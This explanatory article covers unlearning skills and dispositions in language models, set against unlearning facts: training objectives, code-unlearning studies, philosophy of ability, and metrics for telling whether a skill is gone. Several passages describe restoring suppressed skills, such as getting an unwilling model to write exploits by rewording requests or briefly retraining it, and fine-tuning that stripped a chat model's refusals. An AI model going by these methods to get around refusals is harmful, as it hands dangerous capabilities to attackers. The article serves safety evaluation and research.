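# Unlearning skills and behavioral dispositions in AI models, as distinct from unlearning facts

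## How does forgetting a skill or a habit differ from forgetting a fact?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model to remove chosen knowledge, skills or behaviors while keeping the rest. *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) traces the field to privacy regulations and the need to remove particular training examples from systems already in use, as when a person asks a company to delete her records after a model has learned from them. Developers of large language models now also want to remove things that no single record contains, such as the ability to break into computers or a tendency to give abusive answers.

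### How a model learns, and how developers make it forget

A language model is a neural network with up to trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the network processes an enormous body of text and code, split into short pieces called tokens. At every position, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, while a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. Gradient descent then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the cycle repeats over the whole corpus. Fine-tuning then applies the same process to a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers, and turns the text predictor into an assistant.

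Developers don't add facts or skills to a model one at a time. Pretraining gives models capabilities "essentially indiscriminately" (Rathi and Radford, 2026, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*), and later training makes those capabilities usable, so developers who dislike part of the result have to remove it afterward.

They usually start from two collections of examples. The forget set shows the target, and the retain set shows what they want to protect. Most methods then train the model a little further on a combined objective:

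L = L_forget + α · L_retain

L_retain is typically the ordinary training loss on the retain set, and α sets how much weight the protection gets. The simplest forget term is the ordinary loss with its sign reversed. If x is a prompt from the forget set, y the unwanted continuation, and p(y | x) the probability that the model gives to y after x, then

L_forget = average over the forget set of log p(y | x)

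Lowering this quantity pushes the probability of y toward zero. Researchers call the method gradient ascent because it raises the same loss that training lowered. The logarithm of a probability has no lower bound, so the procedure has no natural stopping point and keeps distorting the weights long after the model has stopped producing y. Lizzo and Heck call such methods notoriously unstable at scale and note that they damage unrelated abilities. The retain term is one remedy. Another is negative preference optimization, which compares the probability of y with the probability the original model gave it, and passes the comparison through a function that flattens out once the new probability is far below the old one.

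The unlearning objective does not depend on what the examples in the forget set represent. A developer can apply the same objective to a phone number or to a thousand working programs, but what the model loses may differ.

### Four things a coding model might forget

A model that helps programmers may have memorized a source file, so that it supplies the second half word for word when given the first. It may know an outdated function name, such as torch.svd in the PyTorch numerical library, for which torch.linalg.svd is now the recommended replacement. It can write Python. It may also have a habit of writing insecure code, such as pasting a user's text straight into a database query, which lets an attacker slip in commands, even though it writes the safe version when asked.

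The function name is a fact, a single statement that a model can reproduce or answer questions about. The memorized file is longer but belongs in the same category, because someone can write it down in full and check whether the model still produces it.

A skill, such as writing Python, is the ability to perform an open-ended class of tasks, including ones the model never saw in training. Even if a developer suppressed ten thousand Python programs one by one, the model would still have the skill if it could solve a new problem in Python.

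Writing insecure queries is a disposition, meaning something a model tends to do in given circumstances, even if it could do otherwise. The relevant measure is how often the model writes them. A model that has lost the habit may still know exactly what an insecure query looks like, and that knowledge is useful for reviewing code.

Facts, skills and habits overlap somewhat. A function name is one fact, but a programmer may need it in any number of programs, so unlearning it has to carry over to programs that are not in the forget set. A habit may first appear as a set of specific bad examples, which tempts people to treat it as content.

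### What "code unlearning" removes

In most recent papers on "code unlearning", the goal is to remove content from a model while preserving its ability to code, although the phrase suggests removing that ability.

*Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) covers three tasks: forgetting copyrighted files, insecure code and deprecated functions. The first task used 100 files from The Stack, a large public collection of code. The model was given the first half of each file, and its continuation was compared with the real second half to measure overlap. The study also used HumanEval, a set of short programming problems scored by running tests, to check that the model could still code. In a preliminary trial, four existing methods, including gradient ascent, scored around 90% on forgetting the files, but the models' coding performance fell by more than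 60%. Some models refused to write code at all, while others produced strings of line breaks or programs with broken syntax. Even for a developer who wanted to remove the coding skill, this would be a success only if the model kept its other abilities, which a coding benchmark does not measure.

Their own method, PROD, can remove a file's content from a model while leaving its programming skill in place. At each position in an unwanted file, PROD takes the model's original probabilities for the next token, sets the probability of the file's actual token to zero, and redistributes it among the other tokens in proportion to their original probabilities. It then keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 80% of the total, and trains the model toward the resulting distribution. The second-best token at a given point in a program is usually sensible code too, so the model learns to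 write different code that is still Python.

The same restraint applies to deprecated function names. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, started from 145 pairs of old and new functions across eight Python libraries. They sampled five completions from the model for each piece of code and kept only the cases where the old function appeared. In one case, the program had to check whether an object was close enough to its goal. One completion used the deprecated torch.norm, one used its official replacement, and the other three used different approaches, with functions such as torch.abs and torch.isclose. Liu and colleagues therefore lower the probability of the old name without prescribing a successor. They also test whether the forgetting holds in new code contexts and whether the model's use of unrelated functions stays the same. Of the eight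 methods they compared on three models, gradient difference had the best overall trade-off. This method is the basic objective above, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set.

*UNBIND* (Shan, Xin and colleagues, 2026) most cleanly separates recall of particular code from the ability to write code. While the model generates text, a detector monitors the internal activations at one layer. When they resemble those that accompany the target code, the method shifts them in a direction that makes the target's next token less likely. Across two models and two collections of code, overlap with the target files fell by 97.3% to 99.1%. Before the intervention, 188 to 262 of every 300 targets yielded a verbatim run of at least 50 tokens; afterwards, at most two did. The models solved at most two fewer problems on an extended version of HumanEval and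 six fewer on a second benchmark. Shan and colleagues state that "unlearning" here describes behavior while the intervention is active. The method doesn't change the weights, so the files are still in them.

*Scrub It Out!* (2025) presents an even more fine-grained method, CodeEraser, which applies gradient ascent to the sensitive segments of a program and ordinary training to the surrounding code. Training on the surrounding code helps preserve the model's coding skill.

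Only the insecure-code task comes close to testing a disposition. Jiang and colleagues used 1,916 samples covering 50 recognized kinds of weakness in eight programming languages. Half of the score is based on text, but the other half comes from an analysis tool that checks whether the new code contains a flaw, however it is worded, which is a fair way to measure a habit. However, the test prompts end just before a point where someone has already found a vulnerability, whereas programmers want an assistant to be careful in programs nobody has examined yet.

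### Who wants a skill or a habit gone

People want to remove skills from models mainly because they fear misuse. Rathi and Radford want models that can help with biology research but cannot help synthesize a bioweapon, or that can write good prose but cannot run a disinformation campaign. When the AI developer Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4.7 model in April 2026, it disclosed that it had experimented during training with efforts to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities. Training a model to refuse is the more familiar precaution, but the model keeps the skill, and anyone who gets around the refusal can use it.

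Ownership is a different motive for removing a skill. Suppose a company trains its model on step-by-step mathematical solutions generated by a competitor's model, against the competitor's terms, and the model gets better at mathematics. The competitor may care little whether the model can recite those solutions and object mainly to the improvement. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a narrower case, in which Cheng and Amiri's ToolDelete method removes a model's ability to use one particular software tool.

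The complaints about dispositions are different. Lizzo and Heck list biased reasoning, toxic responses and backdoors, which are hidden behaviors set off by a trigger in the prompt. The 2025 survey mentions faulty patterns of reasoning and harmful values. For code, the complaint is poor quality. Jiang and colleagues cite research in which up to 40% of the code that models suggested may have contained security flaws.

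How thorough unlearning must be depends on the reason for it. Hardly anyone wants insecure code from a coding assistant, so getting the model to stop writing it solves most of the problem. But somebody will try to recover a dangerous skill, so unlearning must also make that skill hard to restore.

### Knowing how and knowing that

If a skill is just a large collection of facts, a long enough forget set should remove it. Philosophers have debated since the 1940s whether human skills can be reduced to facts in this way. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle attacked the view that knowing how to do something amounts to knowing that certain things are true, which he called the "intellectualist legend".

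The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out Ryle's main arguments. One is that facts are not sufficient for skill, since no list of truths would make a stupid player clever as soon as he was told them. Another borrows a puzzle from Lewis Carroll, in which a student accepts the premises of an argument but does not see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds that if the premises hold, then so does the conclusion. The student accepts this too but still does not see that the conclusion follows, and more truths of the same kind do not help because he lacks the ability to draw the inference. Ryle also observed that people learn skills by degrees but pick up a fact more or less at once, writing that "truths can be imparted, procedures can only be inculcated."

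Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson revived the intellectualist view in 2001, and Navarro (2021), in *Knowing how to*, credits them with starting the contemporary debate. Their argument begins with grammar. "Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper" is true if she knows a proposition that answers the question of where to find one. By analogy, "Mary knows how to swim" is true if she knows, of some way of swimming, that it is a way in which she could swim. One can easily object that a beginner could believe an instructor who points at a swimmer and truthfully says, "that is a way in which you could swim too", and still be unable to swim. Intellectualists often reply that the beginner does not know the proposition in the right way, under what they call a practical mode of presentation. Critics find this notion obscure, or suspect that it is know-how under another name.

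The psychological evidence also leaves unclear whether skills can be separated from factual knowledge. After brain surgery, the patient known as HM could form no new memories of facts or events, yet over ten trials he got better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror. He seems to have learned a skill without learning new facts, but at the start of each trial someone had to tell him again what the task was, and he could not do it until then.

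On either view, deleting statements about a skill may leave the skill intact. If Ryle is right, deleting statements about Python does not affect the ability to write it. If Stanley and Williamson are right, that ability is knowledge of a proposition, but held in a practical form that the beginner at the pool did not get from being told. A forget set of statements could miss that too. These arguments are about people, however. A language model learns facts and skills by the same procedure and stores them in the same weights, so whether the two can be separated in a model is a question for experiments.

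### Why the retraining standard fits data and not skills

For the deletion of data there is a precise account of success. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, state it formally and want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for it. Let D be the training data, F the part that has to go, and R what remains. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so training on R gives a probability distribution over possible models. Unlearning is exact if the model it produces follows that same distribution. Since this is rarely attainable, most researchers settle for an approximate version, in which the distance between the two distributions stays below some tolerance τ:

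Dist(unlearned model, model retrained on R) ≤ τ

The distance may cover the models' weights or only their behavior. Either way, the retraining standard compares the unlearned model with one trained from scratch without F.

This standard works very well for the memorized source file, and it handles cases that a simple test of output gets wrong. If another file that stays in the data contains the same passage, the retrained model may reproduce it, so the unlearned model is allowed to as well. If the unlearned model refuses every question about the file, its overlap with the text drops to zero, but it fails the standard because a model that had never seen the file would not be expected to refuse. Retraining a large model is expensive, so Yoon and colleagues accept a substitute, such as the last checkpoint saved before training on F began.

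To apply the retraining standard to Python, someone has to choose F, and the natural first choice is every Python file. The remaining data would still include tutorials and forum answers full of short Python fragments, along with all the code in related languages. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, showed a basic command of French when suitably prompted, even though its developers trained it on English documents containing only occasional scraps of French. A model retrained without Python files may well pick up Python in the same way. An unlearned model that still writes Python would then meet the retraining standard, even though the goal was to remove that skill.

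*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) suggests that widening F does not lead to a natural stopping point. The study used influence functions, which estimate, without retraining, how a model's answer would change if one document were removed from the training data. They therefore approximate the retraining standard one document at a time. The study covered two models, with 7 and 35 billion weights, and a sample of five million pretraining documents, using 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones for each model.

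Each factual question drew on a mostly distinct set of documents. The answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions in the smaller model and 30% in the larger, but almost never for the mathematical questions. For those, each document usually mattered less, and a document that helped with one problem tended to help with others of the same type, often because it demonstrated the procedure. Code was also heavily overrepresented among the influential documents, so a forget set for calculating slopes would include programming data. The tasks were easy and influence functions rest on many approximations, but the results indicate that a skill draws a little from each of a great many documents, rather than from a short list as a fact does.

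*The Frontier of Data Erasure* (Qu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) had already described training data with "interwoven lineages", using Newton's laws and people's everyday experience as an example. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic, April 2026) provides a more pressing example. It reports that Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to find and exploit software flaws, and that the ability emerged from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. It is hard to see what F would be in that case other than most of what makes the model useful.

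Rathi and Radford provide a serious counterexample. They filtered medical text out of pretraining, and their largest models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions with no noticeable loss on other subjects. So the boundary between what to remove and what to keep can be good enough if it covers a whole domain. Medicine is a favorable case, though, because it has its own vocabulary and its exams reward knowing facts. Planning and debugging have neither advantage, and they appear in text on many subjects.

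Some skills and dispositions have a known source, so the retraining standard applies to them in full. Yoon and colleagues use the term "derived capabilities" for competence that comes from F but extends beyond the examples in it. If F contains the competitor's mathematical solutions, the unlearned model must lose whatever ability the retrained model would lack, and testing it on the original problems cannot show whether it has. The same standard applies to poisoned data, which an attacker plants to induce a bad behavior. Yoon and colleagues cite experiments by Pawelczyk and colleagues in which existing methods often failed to remove the behavior even though the forget set consisted entirely of the poison.

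Yoon and colleagues conclude that everything else should go by another name, such as suppression or alignment, though they would accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term if qualifiers made the promised guarantee clear. Their worry about loose guarantees is justified, but most of the literature already uses the word broadly, and a new label would not provide a way to measure success. A developer who fears that a model will help people break into computer networks wants that ability gone, whichever documents taught it, even if a model retrained without those documents would still have it. Success then depends on what the model can do afterwards, and a model that writes no exploits may have lost the ability or may still have it but refuse to use it.

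## Does a forgotten skill mean the model cannot or will not?

Distinguishing a lost ability from an unused one requires elicitation, which is any effort to bring out a model's best performance. Elicitation might be a plain request, a prompt with worked examples, a thousand attempts from which the user keeps the best, or a brief round of further training.

Let S(M, e) be the average score of model M, under elicitation method e, on tasks drawn from the whole class that makes up the skill. Let τ be a threshold below which a score counts as failure. Let B be a budget of effort, in money, computing time or training examples, and let E(B) be the set of methods that cost no more than B. A model has an incapacity for the skill, at budget B, if

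maximum over e in E(B) of S(M, e) < τ

The test for unwillingness looks only at ordinary prompts p, the kind that users type without trying to get around anything:

average over ordinary prompts p of S(M, p) < τ

Every incapable model also meets the test for unwillingness, because an ordinary prompt takes almost no effort and so belongs to E(B), and an average over such prompts cannot exceed the best score in the set. But a model can meet the test for unwillingness without being incapable. For example, it may refuse every plain request for code but write good programs when the request is part of a story. Its ordinary score is then near zero, and its best score is well above τ. Strictly, then, a model is unwilling if it fails in ordinary use but is not incapable. "Unwilling" describes the model's behavior and does not imply that it has a will.

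A model is incapable only relative to a budget B. A larger budget adds methods to E(B) and removes none, so the best score cannot fall. A budget large enough to train a coding model from scratch is enough to give any model the skill, so no model is incapable at every budget. It makes more sense to find the smallest budget that raises the score to τ and compare it with the budget needed to teach the skill to a similar model that never had it. If the two are about equal, the unlearning method could hardly have done more.

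*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) applies a budget of attempts to single problems. It sets one threshold for the chance of a correct answer below which success is statistically impossible, and a higher one above which the model solves the problem reliably. Between the two, success depends on how many attempts the model gets. A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success in 300. This is a problem if the task is to write an exploit, because an attacker can test each attempt.

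*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) separates latent capabilities from absent ones by the method needed to produce them, not by how much effort that takes. A capability is latent if prompting or steering the model's activations can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training. This test is convenient, but it counts every skill that needs training to return as absent, even one that returns too quickly for the model to be learning it from scratch.

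### Three models that score zero

Suppose three models all score zero on a test of short programming problems. One refuses to write code, one produces garbled output, and one cannot program. Jiang and colleagues ended up with models of the first two kinds when they tried existing unlearning methods.

A single wrong answer is weak evidence that a model lacks a skill. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists unstable generation, ambiguous wording and faulty parsing of the answer as reasons why a model may fail an item without lacking the capability. Reading the answers helps, but a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. A model that refuses to write a program may also be unable to write one, so the tester has to change something and see whether the answers change.

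| What the tester does | Model that refuses | Model with garbled output | Model that cannot program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reads the answers | Polite refusals | Line breaks, broken syntax | Readable attempts that do the wrong thing |
| Rewords the request, or supplies the first lines of the program | Working programs | Little change | Still wrong |
| Compares the probabilities the model gives to a correct and a faulty program | Usually favors the correct one | May favor the correct one | Close to guessing |
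| Trains it on twenty solved sorting problems, then tests it on other kinds | Solves many kinds | Solves many kinds | Solves little beyond sorting |

The training step is the most informative. Twenty sorting problems cannot teach a model to parse text or search a graph, so a model that can do those things afterwards must have kept most of the skill. The model with garbled output therefore belongs with the one that refuses, even though garbled output doesn't look like reluctance. Training on a few thousand varied problems would be much harder to interpret, because it might teach the third model to program.

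### Is a refusing model's ability masked?

Philosophers have worked on a similar puzzle about human abilities. A simple account, dating to G. E. Moore in 1912, is that a person has an ability if she would succeed if she tried. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, call this account "almost uncontroversially false" and give two kinds of counterexample.

An ability can be masked, which means that it is still there but something prevents its exercise. A drunk gymnast would fall over if she tried a handstand, but she hasn't lost the ability to do one. The idea comes from work on dispositions such as fragility. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), a glass wrapped in packing material would survive a blow but is still fragile, because the packing only blocks the process that leads from the blow to the breaking. A fink,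 by contrast, removes the disposition itself at the critical moment, like a safety device that makes a live wire go dead just before someone touches it.

The other kind is the averted attempt. A man with a phobia cannot bring himself to try to touch a spider. If he did try, he would touch it, because he would only try if he had no phobia. Moore's account therefore wrongly implies that he can touch the spider.

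A model that garbles its output is like the drunk gymnast because it starts the task but something spoils the performance. A model that refuses is more like the man with the phobia because it never starts. The philosopher Kadri Vihvelin draws a similar distinction about a woman in a coma. The coma may have disabled whatever mechanism lets her raise her arm, or it may have left the mechanism intact and only kept her from trying. In the second case, Vihvelin thinks it is right in some contexts to say that she can raise her arm but cannot try to, and right in others to say that she can't raise it. Vetter and Jaster reply that, in one important sense, having an ability includes being able to initiate the action. By that standard, a model that always refuses lacks the ability. But a person who wants an exploit can get the model to start by rewording the request or retraining it, so the risk of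 misuse depends on whether the mechanism is intact.

The mask's location raises another problem, because packing material lies outside the glass, while safety training puts the refusal into the model's own weights. Handfield and Bird, in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, argue that an object with a built-in mask doesn't have the disposition at all. Their example is a pile of uranium above critical mass, with boron rods that drop into it when radiation rises. The uranium alone is disposed to melt down, but the whole system of uranium, rods and release mechanism is not. Likewise, a model behind a separate filter keeps its skill, though the product as a whole does not provide exploits. If the refusal is in the weights, their argument implies that the model itself has no disposition to write exploits on request. *Superficial dispositionalism* (2010) defends the opposite view, that anyone who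 accepts masks at all should accept internal ones.

The dispute matters less for unlearning than it might seem, because a skill and a disposition are different targets. Whichever philosopher is right, refusal training can remove a model's disposition to comply without removing the skill. Whether that is dangerous depends on who can disable the refusals.

The closest philosophical match to the formal definitions is a newer proposal by Jaster, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) summarizes. On this view, someone has an ability if she succeeds in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which she intends to act. "High enough" corresponds to τ, and the choice of relevant situations serves much of the same purpose as the budget.

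### What fine-tuning leaves in place

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied what happens inside small models when further training seems to remove a skill. They count a model as having a capability if a simple linear formula applied to the activations at some layer gives the right answer for every input in the relevant domain, even if the model doesn't output that answer.

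Nobody knows exactly which skills a commercial language model has, so Jain and colleagues built models whose skills they could specify. They used a tool called Tracr to compile some from short programs, and trained others on strings from an artificial grammar. In the main experiment, a model learned to count how often a, b or c occurs in a string, among other tasks, and was then fine-tuned to count only b. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, each string contained exactly one more b than a, so a model could answer correctly by counting the a's and adding one.

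Models that had seen very little b-counting in pretraining took this shortcut, and their accuracy at counting a fell sharply. But most of the old skill remained inside the models. In most settings, a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, could still recover the number of a's. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, which keeps each change to the weights small, Jain and colleagues could restore the counting of a by deleting 5 to 15 neurons, though this harmed performance on the new task. They call such a small, local change on top of an existing skill a wrapper. Similarly, the compiled models still directed their attention to the a's after gentle fine-tuning to count b.

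Jain and colleagues then trained the models to count a's again. When pretraining had included plenty of practice counting b's, accuracy became very high within 100 to 1,000 steps. When it had not, recovery took about 3,000 steps. A comparison model that had originally learned to count b's needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate to learn to count a's. Compared with that model, the surviving skill eliminated most of the steps in the first case and about a third in the second.

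A more realistic test used language models that write simple children's stories. Jain and colleagues trained them to include features such as a plot twist, and then used several kinds of fine-tuning to stop them from writing twists. One of the resulting models put a twist in 12% of its stories, according to an automatic classifier. So did a control model that had never seen a twist in pretraining. Judged by their stories, the two were equally ignorant of twists, but they responded very differently when both received training on stories that had them:

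| Training steps on stories with twists | Model fine-tuned to drop twists | Control that never saw twists in pretraining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

The gap at 30 steps is the study's best evidence that a model can behave like one without the skill in ordinary use and still differ from it internally. The gap had disappeared by 3,000 steps, so a tester who ran all 3,000 without recording the early ones would have missed it.

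These results come from ordinary fine-tuning of small models, at learning rates 10 to 100 times lower than in pretraining, so they don't set a limit on what unlearning can do. At the higher of the two rates, when the old skill was useful only as a shortcut, probes recovered the count of a's less well, which suggests that training can damage a skill if the learning rate is high enough.

Fine-tuning can leave an answer intact until very late in a larger model's computation. In *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not*, Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues (2024) trained models with 7 and 13 billion weights to reply "forgot" when the prompt marked the answer as something to forget. The correct answer formed in the middle layers and remained until the final layer, where the model switched to "forgot". This is unsurprising, since the training rewarded that reply, but it shows that a model can appear to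 have forgotten an answer when only the last step of its computation has changed.

### Performance that collapses while the knowledge stays

Shallow forgetting also happens unintentionally. When developers train a model on one task after another, its performance on the earlier tasks often falls sharply. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that much of this is a loss of "task alignment", meaning the model's ability to apply what it knows to a particular task.

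To test the idea, they invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, a university, an employer and three other attributes. They trained a new model on biographies of 100,000 of them, taught it to answer questions about people from that group, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 people who were not in its earlier training data. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

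Zheng and colleagues then retrained the model briefly on half of the original questions and tested it on the other half. One invented person's birthday gives no clue to another's, so a model that had lost the facts would have scored close to zero on the untouched half. The model scored nearly 100% when retrained within those first 150 steps and 96% when retrained after the full new task, so almost all the facts had survived. Zheng and colleagues define spurious forgetting roughly as a drop in performance that can be reversed by training on data with no overlapping knowledge.

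This definition is harder to apply to a skill. Programming problems, unlike facts about invented people, are related to one another, so training on half of a large set of Python problems could well teach a model to solve the other half. The tester needs either a very small training set, as with the twenty sorting problems, or a control like the one never trained on a twist.

They also tested skills and a disposition. When they trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model on a series of eight tasks, including code completion and mathematical reasoning, accuracy on a task sometimes fell to zero and then rebounded as training continued on later tasks. In another experiment, Llama-2-7B-Chat at first resisted every harmful request in a standard test. Ten training examples that gave it a new, obedient identity cut the share it resisted to 0%, and ten examples of refusals then raised it to about 99%.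 Whatever made the model refuse had evidently survived. This is useful when the lost behavior is wanted, but a bad habit that seems to have been unlearned may return just as easily.

In October 2026, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, offered a mechanism. They also used invented biographies, and arranged the new facts so that their answers came from a part of the vocabulary that one group of old facts never used. Recall of that group collapsed, partly recovered as training on the new facts continued, and then slowly eroded. To find out why, they tracked the scores that the model gives to possible answers before converting them to probabilities. For each old fact a, they split the change in its scores since the start of fine-tuning into two parts:

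change in scores for a = c + v_a

Here c is the average change over all old facts of the same kind, and v_a is the remainder specific to a. Subtracting c eliminated the collapse and left only the slow erosion. The new answers all lie in one region, so early in training every update pushes the model's representations in the same direction, and old facts move along with the new ones. This hides the old answers but preserves the differences between them. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the normalization layers, which rescale its activations, cause training to reverse much of the shift, but the fact-specific changes keep accumulating and do lasting damage.

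The collapse also appeared in OLMo 2 1B, a language model pretrained on real text. Recall of the old facts recovered with further training when the new facts were arbitrary, but never when they concerned real products, whose type hints at the manufacturer. In both cases, Palit and colleagues restored most of the old facts by removing only the strongest direction from the change in each weight matrix. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. A model may therefore appear to have permanently lost facts when one shared shift is blocking recall of most of them. An outsider could not easily use this edit to recover an unlearned skill, because it requires the original weights, and anyone who has those already has a model with the skill.

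Palit and colleagues studied facts in only one pretrained language model and did not test any unlearning methods. Still, an unlearning method that pushes thousands of different requests toward the same refusal seems likely to produce a large shared shift. Its developer should check for one before concluding that the skill is gone.

### When unwillingness is enough

A company that serves a model through an interface can make a good case for settling for a model that is unwilling to use a skill rather than unable to. Its users cannot delete neurons or retrain the weights, so they have to work through prompts, which the company can filter. It can also watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes general from specific abilities with the example of a trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet. She has the general ability to serve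 but lacks the specific one. A model behind a well-guarded interface may be in a similar position with exploits. Leaving the skill in place also spares related abilities that deeper removal might damage, including those that defenders use.

Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, distinguish suppressing a behavior, weakening the internal representations behind it, and true forgetting, defined as meeting the retraining standard. They judge that suppression is enough to stop a model from reproducing copyrighted text under standard conditions. They also judge that it protects other material against casual extraction attempts, but not against someone who searches systematically for prompts that work, even without access to the weights. For hazardous knowledge, they consider true forgetting the minimum, and they find that no method they reviewed achieves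 it. Even true forgetting might not remove a skill, since a retrained model may learn it from the remaining data.

Once a model's weights are published or stolen, the model needs to be incapable of the skill, not just unwilling to use it. Attackers can then put as much effort into recovering the skill as their resources allow, and nobody can monitor their attempts or withdraw the model. A company that keeps its weights private but lets customers fine-tune the model also gives them more ways to recover the skill, perhaps without meaning to. Jain and colleagues warn that training on a seemingly unrelated task can accidentally remove a safety wrapper, so the skill can return without any attacker.

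One advantage of unwillingness is that a developer can measure it directly by sampling ordinary prompts and counting failures. Incapacity is the claim that no feasible method would restore the skill, including methods nobody has thought of yet. The evidence for it is failed attempts to restore the skill, so its strength depends on the ability of the people who tried.

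## How can one tell that a skill is gone?

Any attempt to bring a skill back is judged by a test score, and a low score is hard to interpret without knowing what a model that lacks the skill would get. On two-choice questions, guessing gets half of them right. In *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024) used this score as the baseline for two measures of forgetting. They converted 21 existing tests, on subjects from science to grammar, into two-choice questions by pairing each correct answer with one wrong one. For each test, they fine-tuned a model on the correct answers to see how well it could do, then trained it on random answers to make it forget.

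forget gap = accuracy after forgetting − chance

forget ratio = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance)

Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.62 on a test where guessing would score 0.50. The model is still 0.12 above chance, but it was 0.40 above chance before, so it has lost 0.28 / 0.40 = 0.70, or 70%, of its above-chance accuracy. A ratio of 1 would mean that it now does no better than guessing.

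The gap between a model's final accuracy and chance can mislead because it ignores where the model started. If chance is 0.50, a model that ends at 0.55 has a gap of 0.05 whether it started at 0.95 or 0.56. The ratio, meaning the share of the model's original above-chance accuracy that was removed, is 0.89 in the first case and only 0.17 in the second. But the ratio becomes unreliable when the starting accuracy is close to chance. With a thousand questions, random variation typically moves an accuracy of 0.55 by about 0.016 in either direction, which would shift that 0.17 by about 0.26.

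A score below chance doesn't indicate extra forgetting, because a model must still distinguish right answers from wrong ones to be wrong that often. If accuracy on two-choice questions fell to 0.30, the ratio would be 1.5, but reversing the model's answers would give an accuracy of 0.70.

### Combining forgetting with what remains

Neither measure covers damage to the rest of the model. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, propose a single score for both, called S-unlearning. Let R be accuracy on a general test with four options per question, where guessing gives 0.25. The chance-corrected version is

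R̄ = (R − 0.25) / 0.75

with negative values counted as zero. Let Ū be the amount of forgetting, also between 0 and 1. For dangerous knowledge, Ū is one minus the chance-corrected accuracy on the forget test, and for toxicity it is one minus the toxicity of the model's output. Then

S-unlearning = Ū · R̄

A model that scores 0.55 on the forget test and 0.60 on the general test before unlearning has a Ū of 0.60, an R̄ of 0.47 and a product of 0.28. If unlearning lowers the forget score to 0.25 and leaves the general score unchanged, the product rises to 0.47. If it also lowers the general score to 0.40, the product is 0.20, which is worse than before unlearning. Multiplying Ū by R̄ therefore prevents a method from earning a good score by badly damaging the model.

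The same example shows that the S-unlearning score is easy to misread. The untouched model scores 0.28 even though it has forgotten nothing, because it never knew all the answers, and even perfect unlearning cannot raise its score above 0.47. The untouched models that Atil and colleagues tested scored between 0.27 and 0.30 on dangerous knowledge. S-unlearning is therefore only useful for comparing versions of one model, and the comparison must always include the original.

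### One attempt or fifty

Programming problems have no answer options, so blind guessing scores close to zero. To account for repeated attempts, researchers report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes the problem's tests. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A low pass@1, the chance of solving a task in one attempt, doesn't show that a model is incapable of the task. A model with a pass@1 of 5% has a pass@50, the chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts succeeds, of 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%.

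It doesn't rule it out either. A benchmark's pass@1 is an average over problems, and a model that always solves one problem in twenty and never solves the others also averages 5%. Its pass@50 is still 5%. The only way to distinguish these models is to sample many attempts per problem. If c of n attempts succeed, the standard unbiased estimate is

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no success.

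More attempts also raise the score of a model that never had the knowledge. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) adapted the same estimator to leaked facts, using a test about invented authors. After unlearning with negative preference optimization, the model leaked the answer 21% of the time with one attempt and 75% of the time with 128. But the rate for a model retrained without data on those authors also rose, from 17% to 62%. Plausible guesses can therefore explain most of the apparent leak at 128 attempts. The effect is stronger on four-option questions, where a guesser has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten tries. Repeated attempts are most informative for tasks that are hard to get right by luck, such as writing a working program.

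Unlearning papers also use pass@1 to check that coding ability has survived, but small benchmarks are poor at this. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) compares two unlearned versions of a model on HumanEval, which has 164 problems. Pass@1 was 0.451 for one and 0.415 for the other. The difference is six problems, or 0.67 standard errors, which could easily be noise, so a benchmark of this size can't reliably detect a real loss that small.

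### Questions about hacking

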